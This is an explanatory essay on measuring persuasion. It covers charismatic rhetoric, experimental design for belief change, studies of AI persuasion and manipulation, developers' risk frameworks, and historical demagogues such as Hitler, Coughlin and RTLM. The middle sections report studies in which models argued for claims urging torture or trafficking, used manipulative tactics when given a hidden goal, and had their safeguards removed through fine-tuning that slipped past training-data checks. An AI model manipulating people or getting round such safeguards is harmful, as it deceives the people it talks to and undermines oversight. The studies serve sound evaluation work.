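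Elections are closer to the kind of persuasion that worries people. According to *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, the verbal tactics in American presidential candidates' nomination speeches from 1916 to 2008 helped predict who won, even after allowing for the state of the economy. This is a correlation across only 24 elections, and it doesn't show that the speeches won votes. A strong candidate may attract better speechwriters or have more reason to sound confident.

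### Counting the tactics automatically

Coding speeches by hand is slow, which limits how much text researchers can study. In *Harnessing Large Language Models*, Saeid, Krügl and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the work with BERT, a language model suited to classifying text rather than writing it. They trained it on sentences labelled with the nine verbal tactics, and it correctly labelled 98.96% of the test sentences, which it had not seen before.

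Most of the sentences came from ChatGPT. For each tactic, the team wrote a prompt that described it, gave a few examples, and asked for many varied sentences that a speaker might say aloud. They checked the results by hand and added an existing collection of metaphors, which brought the total to 124,776 sentences, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The exercise also shows that a language model can produce each verbal tactic on request, at least one sentence at a time, though imitating how a particular orator combines them is harder.

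Making the corpus this way probably makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. The test sentences came from the same prompts as the training sentences, so they are likely to share patterns in ChatGPT's writing as well as the tactic. Three of the six examples in the published prompt for ambitious goals begin with "By" or "In" and a year. A classifier could learn to rely on future dates and score well on similar sentences, but miss a goal without a date, such as "No child in this city will go to bed hungry." Saeid and colleagues leave testing on real political speeches to future work.

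Each test sentence also appears to have had exactly one tactic, since the numbers of examples for the nine tactics add up to 24,956, the size of the whole test set. If so, the classifier only had to decide which tactic it was. In a real speech, many sentences have none and some have several. For example, "How many more winters must we choose between heating and eating?" is both a rhetorical question and a contrast.

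Accuracy is a poor guide when the thing to be detected is rare. Even in the charismatic envelope speech, with nine yes-or-no judgements for each of its 48 sentences, coders found a tactic in only 44 of 432 cases. A program that always answered "no" would have found no tactics, yet it would have been right 90% of the time on this speech and 96% of the time on the standard one. Agreement between human coders can mislead in the same way. In the first laboratory experiment, the two coders agreed on 99.7% of their judgements about the plain speech but disagreed about the only tactic either of them found.

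False alarms become a serious problem for the same reason. A detector might catch 99% of ambitious goals and wrongly flag 1% of other sentences. If one sentence in a hundred states an ambitious goal, 10,000 sentences contain 100 goals, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900 sentences, so half of the sentences it flags are false alarms. A researcher comparing politicians' speeches with a chatbot's output would need error rates for both kinds of text before trusting a difference between them.

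The classifier has no access to the speaker's delivery, and its labels record only whether a tactic is present, so the one-winged eagle would count as a metaphor.

### Voice, video and the written word

A chatbot usually communicates in writing, without the three delivery tactics. In *Perception of charisma in text and speech* (2024), 149 people read or listened to Brexit speeches by David Cameron, Nicola Sturgeon, Nigel Farage and Theresa May, and rated the speakers' charisma from 1 to 7. Positive words and inclusive language, such as a "we" that takes in the audience, made the written speeches seem more charismatic. The effect was weaker or absent when people heard the same speeches. Wording may count for more when there is no voice to judge by, so a writer could seem charismatic through words alone. But these ratings are impressions of famous politicians, and they don't measure whether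 anyone changed their mind about Brexit.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, randomly assigned American participants to watch persuasive political clips, read detailed transcripts of them, or see neither. People who watched a video were more likely to believe that the events in it had happened. Video had a much smaller advantage in changing attitudes and intended behaviour. The transcripts therefore seem to have kept most of what made the messages persuasive.

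A transcript also keeps the speaker's arguments, so a persuasive transcript doesn't show that the charismatic tactics work in writing. Antonakis and colleagues ran a separate public-goods experiment in which students wrote messages encouraging other players to contribute. The researchers rewrote some messages to include more of the tactics, but this made no difference to contributions. Antonakis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fest and colleagues in which a short charismatic text did increase the effort of online workers. The evidence on written charisma is thin and inconsistent, and again concerns effort and cooperation.

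Distance may matter more than the loss of any particular gesture. *Computational Charisma* (Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2023) reports a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) by Ernst and colleagues. The tactics improved performance by an average of 0.52 standard deviations across four results when leaders and followers met in person, but by only 0.01 across six results in virtual settings. The in-person figure is uncertain because it comes from so few results, but the contrast fits the failed video replication.

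AI systems can now speak aloud, and animated avatars can add a face and gestures, so an AI system could use all twelve tactics. Schuller and colleagues argue that a machine could seem charismatic simply by imitating the right cues, because people tend to attribute behaviour to personality even when something else explains it. However, people mostly use chatbots alone, and in the public-goods games a charismatic speech made little difference to people who watched it alone.

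## How a change of belief is measured

Most of the charisma experiments measured effort, cooperation or impressions of a speaker. To learn whether a message changes beliefs, researchers have to ask people about those beliefs. The basic experiment is much the same whether the message comes from a politician, a stranger or a chatbot.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for the flood barrier. They recruit people, usually through a website that pays them to take part in studies, and ask how much they agree that the council should build the barrier, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). A computer then randomly assigns half of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for the barrier. The other half, the control group, talk to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. The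 table shows invented results for eight people.

| Conversation | Ratings before | Average | Ratings after | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the barrier | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 45 | 45, 45, 60, 70 | 55 | +10 |
| About cooking | 35, 45, 50, 70 | 50 | 35, 50, 55, 68 | 52 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the control group:

effect = (55 − 45) − (52 − 50) = 8 percentage points on the 0–100 scale.

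People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and subtracting the control group's two points allows for this.

Without the first set of ratings, the researchers could only have compared 55 with 52 and would have put the effect at three points. By chance, the people who discussed the barrier had started out less keen on it. In a large experiment, random assignment keeps such imbalances small, so both methods give the right answer on average, but using the first rating still makes the estimate more precise. Suppose each group has 500 people and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Comparing only the final ratings gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first rating reduces the margin to about 1.9 points. Without the first rating, the researchers would need nearly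 three times as many people for the same precision.

In practice, researchers usually make the adjustment with a regression, which fits an equation like this one to everyone's answers:

rating after = a + b × rating before + effect × (1 for the persuasive conversation, 0 for the control).

The regression estimates *b*, the weight given to the first rating, from the data. Setting *b* to 1 would reproduce the subtraction above. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression of this kind for experiments in which people exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader. Its regression also accounts for the issue, the number of conversations a persuadee has already had, and differences between individual persuaders and persuadees.

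Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. If the control group had done nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because ten minutes of chatting might leave people more cheerful or more tired, and either could affect their answers. An active control gives both groups a similar experience, so any difference between their answers is more likely to come from the persuasive content.

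The choice of control also determines what the effect means. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read cards that also argued for one side. The results therefore show how much more a conversation with the model changes people than one-sided reading does. If, compared with a neutral chat, the conversation would move people by 10 points and the cards by 6, this design would find a difference of 4. In the health experiments, people who talked to one version of the model were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read the cards. The cards may have been more persuasive, so this result doesn't mean the model put people off.

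### Points, standard deviations and switched sides

Researchers report effects in several units, which makes studies hard to compare. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites one effect of 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, another of 0.44 standard deviations and a third of 24.1 percentage points. A seven-point scale has six steps from end to end, so 0.71 points on it equals about 12 points on a 0–100 scale.

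Researchers convert an effect from points into standard deviations by dividing it by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an 8-point effect is 0.32 standard deviations. If participants' opinions are more alike and the standard deviation is 16 points, the same effect is 0.5 standard deviations. An effect can therefore look larger in standardised units simply because the participants agreed with each other more to begin with.

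Neither unit measures how many people switched sides. If a conversation raises everyone's rating by 8 points, only people who started between 42 and 50 cross the midpoint. The same average could come from ten people in a hundred moving 80 points each while everyone else stays put. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies, AI moved people by about 14 points on average, and 48% of those who had opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. The 48% covers only opponents and includes any who would have crossed the midpoint anyway.

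Akbulut and colleagues separately count people who switch sides. A belief "flips" if someone starts on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and ends on the model's side. It "strengthens" if someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moves further that way. They report the results as odds ratios. If 30% of people flip after talking to the model and 20% after reading the cards, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, and dividing the first by the second gives about 1.7. Percentages of 5% and 3% also give about 1.7, so a reader needs the percentages to know whether the model flipped ten more people in a hundred than the cards did, or two.

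### The persuasion rate

Economists who study advertising or news coverage often have no ratings to compare. They may know only how many people voted, bought something or gave money, and roughly how many saw the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, compare such studies by their persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded:

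persuasion rate = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, and e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message. The last term, y_0, is the share who would have done it without the message.

Suppose a campaign sends leaflets about the barrier to half the town. Support reaches 50% in that half and 44% in the other. Only 80% of the treatment group read the leaflet, and nobody in the control group sees it, so y_0 is also 44%. The rate is then

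100 × (0.50 − 0.44) / (0.80 − 0) × 1 / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 13%.

Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people who were sent the leaflet, 440 would have supported the barrier anyway and 560 would not. About 448 of those 560 read it, and 60 of those readers, or roughly 13%, changed their minds.

A small effect can therefore imply a high persuasion rate. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. But only 10% of the treatment group received it, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%. The result depends heavily on exposure. If 20% had received the mailing, the rate would be 25%. When researchers don't know how many people read a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treatment group read it and nobody in the control group did, which gives a lower bound on the persuasion rate.

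Leakage into the control group matters too. If 30% of the control group had borrowed the barrier leaflet from a neighbour, the 44% would already include some converts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow show that the support without any leaflet would then be

y_0 = y_C − e_C × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) = 0.44 − 0.30 × 0.06 / 0.50 ≈ 40%,

and the persuasion rate would be about 20%.

These formulas assume that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everyone. Both assumptions are probably false if the people who read a leaflet are the ones most interested in it. Some readers may also turn against the barrier. If a leaflet wins over ten people in a hundred and repels four, the formula gives only the net gain of six. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual measure does not, in general, give the true rate of persuasion for any particular group of people. The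 measure is most useful for rough comparisons of messages that reached very different shares of their audiences.

### What can go wrong in an experiment

Someone who rates the barrier, hears ten minutes of argument for it and is then asked to rate it again can guess what the researchers are studying, and may raise her rating to be helpful. An active control doesn't solve this, because people who chatted about cooking have no reason to think anyone wants them to favour the barrier. A cover story can help. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants they were testing an investment platform. Researchers can also wait until participants have less reason to be polite. Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again five to ten months later and still found a small effect, which they consider hard to explain by a wish to please or by careless answers.

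Paying participants can distort their attention in two ways. Some people rush through a study to collect the money, which makes a message look weaker than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed an engagement check graded by an AI model. Such checks ideally come before the conversation, because a dull conversation could make people fail, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Payment can also hold people's attention for unusually long. Conversations in the political studies lasted a median of 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Reanalysing the experiment can't correct for this effect, so researchers need separate evidence on how long people listen when they aren't paid.

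Volunteers for online studies may also be unusually willing to talk to strangers about politics, and a sample can differ from the population in this way even if it matches on age and sex. Researchers usually address this by checking whether the result holds for different kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, though everyone in those subgroups had volunteered. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a British result may not hold in India.

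If people who dislike the persuasive conversation leave before the final question, those who remain will make it look more effective than it was. Between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees dropped out of each of Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, and in two of them the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore calculated a worst case using a method called Lee bounds. If 95% of one group finish but only 90% of the other, for example, they remove the surplus from the fuller group, about one finisher in nineteen, by dropping those who gave the highest ratings, and recalculate the effect. They then do the same but drop those who gave the lowest ratings instead. The true effect for people who would have finished in either group should lie between the two results, provided that the difference in treatment causes some people to stay or some to leave, but not both. AI was still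 more persuasive than humans in the worst case.

Drop-out is a bigger problem when researchers measure beliefs again after a delay. In the experiment with the seven-point scale, only about half of the sample completed a follow-up ten days later. The effect appeared to fall from 0.71 to 0.41, but with so few people left, the second figure was not significantly different from zero or from the first.

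If a person already rates the barrier at 95 out of 100, their rating can rise by only five points. This is called a ceiling effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement but 3.7 points for those at the 75th. They suggest this may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to change. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing issues that divide people, or by reporting results for opponents separately.

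The choice of issue can also change the result. People may have argued about immigration for twenty years but never thought about a particular food supplement. A researcher could easily pick a topic that made a persuader look very effective or useless, so careful researchers use several topics and fix the list before collecting data. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten British policy positions and let the expert human debaters choose the ones they expected to argue best. AI's lead still ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, so an experiment on one issue could have found a lead about three times as large as an experiment on another.

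### What different outcomes prove

Researchers also have to decide what to measure. The outcomes below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding for the persuadee.

| Outcome | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rated convincingness | People think the message is persuasive | Whether it persuaded them |
| Stated attitude | People give a different answer about the issue | Whether they would act on it |
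| Voting intention | People say they would vote differently | Whether they will vote, and for whom |
| Petition | People will take an easy step in support | Whether they would give up anything for it |
| Donation | People will pay something | Whether their beliefs changed, and whether they would pay more |

Ratings of how convincing an argument is are the weakest evidence, and raters often disagree. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, held 192 debates between 13 students and nine versions of AI debaters, then asked online workers which excerpts contained the more persuasive arguments. The workers' agreement was only 0.188, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average they ranked every AI debater above every student, but the students remained competitive under a formal scoring system in which a debater loses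 by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing their own.

Voting intentions are closer to what campaigns care about, but people may not act on them. In some countries researchers can check public records to see whether a person voted, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe. Because the ballot is secret, the records don't show whom the person voted for.

Asking for a signature or money tests whether people will act. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues invited people to sign a petition and then to donate part of a bonus of about three pounds or dollars to a campaign group. Compared with the cards, talking to the model changed more beliefs and led more people to agree to sign, but it had no significant effect on donations. In the financial experiments, the model changed how people invested a bonus but not whether they asked to see an adviser. In the health experiments, it changed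 some beliefs but had no significant effect on either kind of action. Measuring attitudes is therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

The campaign groups in that study did not exist, although the participants thought they did. Hackenburg and colleagues used a real charity, Save the Children, and let people give it any part of a £1 bonus. A one-point effect means that people gave an average of one extra penny. Donating just to be polite therefore costs participants real money, but a person who gives away 30p that she has just received has not necessarily changed her mind, and she might respond differently to a request for £300.

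### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Many of these difficulties would disappear if people didn't know they were in an experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. For several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. Some comments claimed invented identities, including that of a survivor of sexual assault. Users learned of the experiment from the forum's moderators in April 2025. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

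The setting had scientific advantages, because nobody was paid to read the comments or had any reason to please a researcher. But a delta is only a public statement of a changed view, and some people change their minds without awarding one. Human commenters also choose which posts to answer, so comparing their success with a machine's is not a randomized test. The false identities make the results even harder to interpret, because a comment by a supposed survivor may persuade readers who find a survivor credible, whatever the quality of its argument.

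*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, cites the experiment as one that raised severe ethical concerns even though it avoided the most dangerous topics. The main objection is that the users had agreed to hear opposing views but not to take part in research, and had no way to refuse or withdraw.

The Zurich experiment seems worse than others, and not only because it involved deception. The researchers told false personal stories to strangers who didn't know they were in an experiment, to change their opinions about subjects that mattered to them. Akbulut and colleagues also deceived people, by inventing campaign groups, investment funds and food supplements. But their participants had signed up for a study, an ethics committee supervised it, and at the end everyone watched a video explaining what was false and took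 a compulsory quiz about it. The temporary workers who filled envelopes for the Birmingham hospital didn't know they were in an experiment, but they were doing ordinary paid work for a genuine appeal.

### Cheaper substitutes

The need for consent slows experiments and rules out some topics. No ethics committee would approve a study that measured how many volunteers a chatbot could persuade to join a terrorist group, for example. Developers also want results quickly each time they train a new model, so they often use tests that don't require a human to persuade.

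One such test draws on r/ChangeMyView without posting anything there. OpenAI compared models' replies to posts from the forum with replies that humans had written, and had other people judge how persuasive they were. A model scores at the 80th percentile if the judges find its replies more persuasive than 80% of the human ones. The score is again a rating of how convincing the replies seem, given by people whose own views were not at stake. Kowal and colleagues point out that the model also has no chance to adapt its argument to the person it is trying to persuade. A high percentile doesn't show how large the effect would be, either. If most replies on the forum change nobody's mind, a model could beat 80% of them and still change very few minds.

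Replacing the human judges with an AI model makes the test cheaper and less reliable. Kowal and colleagues asked models to write with varying degrees of persuasive force, then asked a judge model to identify the degree. With two degrees to choose from, the judge was right 86% of the time for messages by GPT-4o and 70% for those by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With a hundred, it was right 1–2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and it chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. Some of the errors may come from the writing models, which may be unable to produce a degree as specific as 62, but either way the judge's score out of 100 does not measure belief.

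Another option is to have a second model play the person being persuaded. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get another to donate money. Kowal and colleagues note that many researchers dispute whether language models respond to persuasion as people do. Akbulut and colleagues also found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. A developer that relied on simulation could therefore misjudge both how its model behaves and how people react.

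Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model tries to persuade. It covers 600 claims, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to murder. The researchers instruct the model to argue for each claim to GPT-4o, which plays a person who starts out disagreeing, with a belief of 20 or less out of 100. The conversation usually lasts three rounds. GPT-4o also labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate program detects refusals. Because the test doesn't measure changes of belief, it matters less that the simulated person is unrealistic.

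Every model that Kowal and colleagues tested would argue for harmless claims. On 100 claims urging serious harm, such as torture or human trafficking, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times, although it refused every direct request to help with the same acts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus attempted it about 30% of the time. The researchers also retrained a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, using a method that got past OpenAI's checks on training data. The original refused 9% to 39% of the time, depending on the kind of harm, and the copy refused at most 2%.

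Three researchers labelled a sample of the messages by hand, and their majority verdict matched the judge model's 84% of the time, but only 77% of the time on the harmful topics that matter most. GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 56% to 74% when other models replaced the judge and the simulated persuadee, so the general finding holds but the exact percentage depends on the models used. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The test also doesn't measure how dangerous an attempt is, since it counts a clumsy appeal to join a terrorist group the same as a skilful one.

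### What developers test

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion by April 2025, when the company stopped testing for it specifically.

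OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion probably meets the last condition least well, because opinions usually change gradually and can change back. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These steps may prevent some harm, but they do not measure how persuasive a new model is.

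The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that persuasion had also disappeared from the list of risks that OpenAI studies without formally tracking. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework overall but criticised it for no longer requiring tests of models after fine-tuning, a form of further training. Such tests matter for persuasion, since Kowal and colleagues' retrained copy of GPT-4o behaved very differently from the original.

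In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets this threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory, and the definition does not specify how many points beliefs must shift, or in how many people, for the change to count as substantial.

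Google DeepMind uses Akbulut and colleagues' experiments as part of its testing for harmful manipulation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, confirms that the company used the same approach on its Gemini 3 Pro model. Besides measuring changes in belief and behaviour, the researchers counted eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They gave the model a hidden goal and told it either to use such tactics or not to deceive anyone.

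In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one of the manipulative tactics under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. But in the health experiments, the version given the first instruction flipped more beliefs than the other. A company that tested only one subject could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether these tactics work.

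## What demagogic speeches and broadcasts did to their audiences

People who worry about persuasive AI often have the demagogues of the twentieth century in mind. If a speaker with a microphone could win over a nation, a machine that talks to millions might do the same. The comparison depends on the demagogues' words having had a large effect. Researchers can't randomly assign towns to hear Hitler, so they compare what people did next in places that were much alike except that some heard the speaker and others did not.

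### Hitler's rallies and the Nazi vote

The German authorities believed that Hitler's speeches worked. Within a fortnight of his rabble-rousing speech in Munich in February 1925, the Bavarian government banned him from speaking in public for two years, and many other regional governments did the same. Between the end of the Bavarian ban in March 1927 and the election of March 1933, he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. During that period, the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

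Unemployment and distrust of the established parties were rising too, so the party might have grown without the speeches. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, separated the two by comparing about 1,000 counties and towns in three steps:

1. They estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each county, using the size of its electorate, how close the last election had been, the distance to an airfield, the strength of the local party, earlier Nazi results, his own earlier visits, and speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker.
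2. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit. They left out unvisited counties close to a rally, because people there could have travelled to it or heard about it from neighbours.
3. They compared how much the Nazi vote changed in the two counties from one election to the next.

The last step, known as difference-in-differences, works like the subtraction in the flood-barrier experiment, but uses the Nazi share of eligible voters instead of ratings. The pairing matters because Hitler tended to speak in populous towns, where the Nazis were gaining less than in the countryside. Without the pairing, his speeches would seem to have lost the party votes.

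Most of the estimated effects are within one percentage point of zero, and few are statistically significant. The estimate for July 1932 is negative, although the party made its largest gain in that election. Between the elections of 1928 and 1930, turnout rose by 2.4 percentage points less near Hitler's appearances than in similar places. This smaller rise seems to have hurt the Communists more than the Nazis, and Selb and Munzert suspect that violence around the rallies kept opponents at home. If so, even when a speech appears to have helped the Nazis, the violence could be the reason.

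The exception is the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days by emergency decree and made no appearances himself. Hitler chartered a plane and spoke 21 times, up to five times a day. The Hertie School press release *Hitler's campaign appearances had little effect on election results* puts his gain near the venues at one to two percentage points. He had started almost 20 points behind, and he still lost. This result has weaker support than the others. It comes from only 52 matched counties, and Selb and Munzert could not check whether visited and unvisited counties had similar voting trends beforehand, because Hitler had not stood in the previous presidential election.

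Selb and Munzert conclude that the speeches had a negligible effect on the party's fortunes. Their evidence is strong against the speeches having produced most of a 34-point rise, but weaker against a modest effect on the people who attended. The average county had about 41,000 eligible voters. If 4,000 of them went to a rally and one in ten changed their vote, the county's result would move by about one point. The study could easily miss a change that small, because its margin of error for speeches in the twelve weeks before the July 1932 election is about 2.5 points either way.

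Some of the more detailed estimates may reflect a small, local effect. In the 1930 municipal results, places within five kilometres of a speech show a Nazi gain of 2.4 points, but the evidence is weak and the gain disappears at greater distances. In supplementary analyses, Selb and Munzert also examined speeches shortly before each election separately, in case the effect wore off. Counties that Hitler visited in the last two weeks before the 1930 election show a gain of 7.5 points, but the comparison uses only 16 counties. Municipal data for the same two weeks show a gain of 2.7 points, which could be due to chance, and speeches in the four weeks before the July 1932 election show a loss of 2.5 points. With so many small comparisons, we should expect a few large estimates in both directions.

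A comparison between counties would also miss anything that affected the whole country equally. If newspapers had carried Hitler's words to every county, places he didn't visit would have changed too. Selb and Munzert think this is unlikely before 1933, because the public media were mostly hostile to him, the party's national paper sold few copies, and much of the German press was local.

### Radio and votes

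Radio reached people who would never have gone to a rally, and its effects are easier to study. Politicians choose where to speak, but hills block radio signals regardless of a town's politics. Two similar towns at the same distance from a transmitter can have very different reception if a ridge stands in front of one of them. If the towns vote differently, and differences such as income don't explain it, the broadcasts probably do. This method measures only who could listen, so researchers need other evidence about who did.

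Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in reception to study how German radio affected support for the Nazis. While democratic governments kept the Nazis off the air and broadcast political news that favoured the government, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, radio began to broadcast in his favour. By the election of 5 March, access to radio was helping the Nazis, although the audience was much the same as a few years earlier.

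Once the dictatorship was in place, radio helped to recruit party members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. But its effect depended on what listeners already believed, so a national average would hide how much it varied. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong. They backfired where it had been weak, and places there with better reception showed less antisemitic behaviour than similar places with worse reception.

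Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the United States, had a popular radio programme but, unlike the German government, no monopoly on broadcasting. He mixed populist attacks on the powerful with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism, and in the 1930s about 30 million people, nearly a quarter of the population, listened every week. He had once supported Franklin Roosevelt but had turned against him by the 1936 presidential election.

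In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) compared places where terrain strengthened or weakened the signal of Coughlin's broadcasts. According to an earlier summary of the work on ScienceNews.dk's *Tianyi Wang* page, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points. Roosevelt won about 61% of the national vote and carried all but two states, so Coughlin did not come close to changing the outcome.

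A change of two points in the total vote can mean that a large share of listeners changed their minds, since most people in a given place weren't listening. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with about 11% for Fox News and 6–20% for news media in most earlier studies. He described this as persuading over a quarter of Coughlin's listeners to vote against Roosevelt, but the actual share was smaller, because the rate excludes listeners who would have voted against Roosevelt anyway. Coughlin is still the best-documented example of a demagogue who changed votes without controlling the state.

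Coughlin's broadcasts had a larger effect among Catholics. They may have trusted him more because he was a priest, or his sermons may have drawn on beliefs they already held. Aristotle would have excluded the first explanation from the art of rhetoric, since a priest's standing comes from his office and not from the speech. A reception study can't separate the two explanations, or show whether Coughlin's style added anything to his message. Testing the effect of his style would have required broadcasting the same attacks on Roosevelt in a flat voice for comparison.

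### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

The Rwandan radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. Many accounts treat the station as a main cause of the killing. To estimate how much of the violence it caused, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares villages that could receive its broadcasts with villages where hills blocked them. The paper measures participation by the number of people prosecuted for genocide crimes in each village.

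He estimates that RTLM's broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part, accounting for roughly 10% of the overall violence. These figures imply that there were about half a million perpetrators, and that about nine in ten would have taken part without the broadcasts.

The broadcasts increased killing by both organised militias and ordinary civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott also found that militia violence rose in villages near those with reception, and that these spillovers accounted for most of the additional militia violence. They came through contact between people, perhaps because militias recruited in neighbouring villages or because men joined when they saw others joining.

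A 2009 draft of the paper modelled the station as a public signal about the value of taking part in violence. In such a model, a listener learns about the benefits and risks of joining in, and knows that his neighbours have heard the same thing. He may kill because he now expects others to, or expects the authorities to reward it, even if he hates no one more than he did before. A broadcast can have this effect without any rhetorical skill.

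The political scientist Scott Straus has argued that RTLM's messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a blog post that compares his view with an early version of the radio study, finds this plausible and notes that the study can't disprove it. The study estimated what the station added in Rwanda in 1994, when a civil war was under way and militias were already armed. Both claims can be true because the estimate doesn't show what the same broadcasts would have done in a peaceful country.

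The measurements are also uncertain. A village with a signal may have had few radios, and some listeners will have heard the broadcasts at a neighbour's house or a bar. Prosecutions depend on witnesses coming forward, so the estimate would be wrong if people in villages with good reception were more willing or less willing than people elsewhere to name the killers. Neither problem makes the effect disappear, but the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than it looks.

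### What ordinary campaigns achieve

The study of campaign effects began with the fear that campaigns could manipulate the public. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had seen the influence Hitler's propaganda seemed to have, interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign. He expected to find evidence of manipulation, but as Selb and Munzert recount, he found that the campaign mostly activated views people already held.

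Later experiments have confirmed that persuasion in ordinary elections is difficult. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments in which American campaigns tried to reach randomly chosen voters through methods such as home visits, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They also ran nine more experiments of their own, in which the average effect was again zero.

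Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify voters it might persuade. Campaigns also had an effect when they contacted people long before election day and researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before people voted.

Advertisements have slightly larger effects, at least when researchers make sure that people watch them. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 randomized experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a 0–100 scale. The effect on voting intentions was smaller. Effects varied little with whether the advertisement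 attacked or promoted a candidate, who paid for it, when it ran, or which party the viewer supported.

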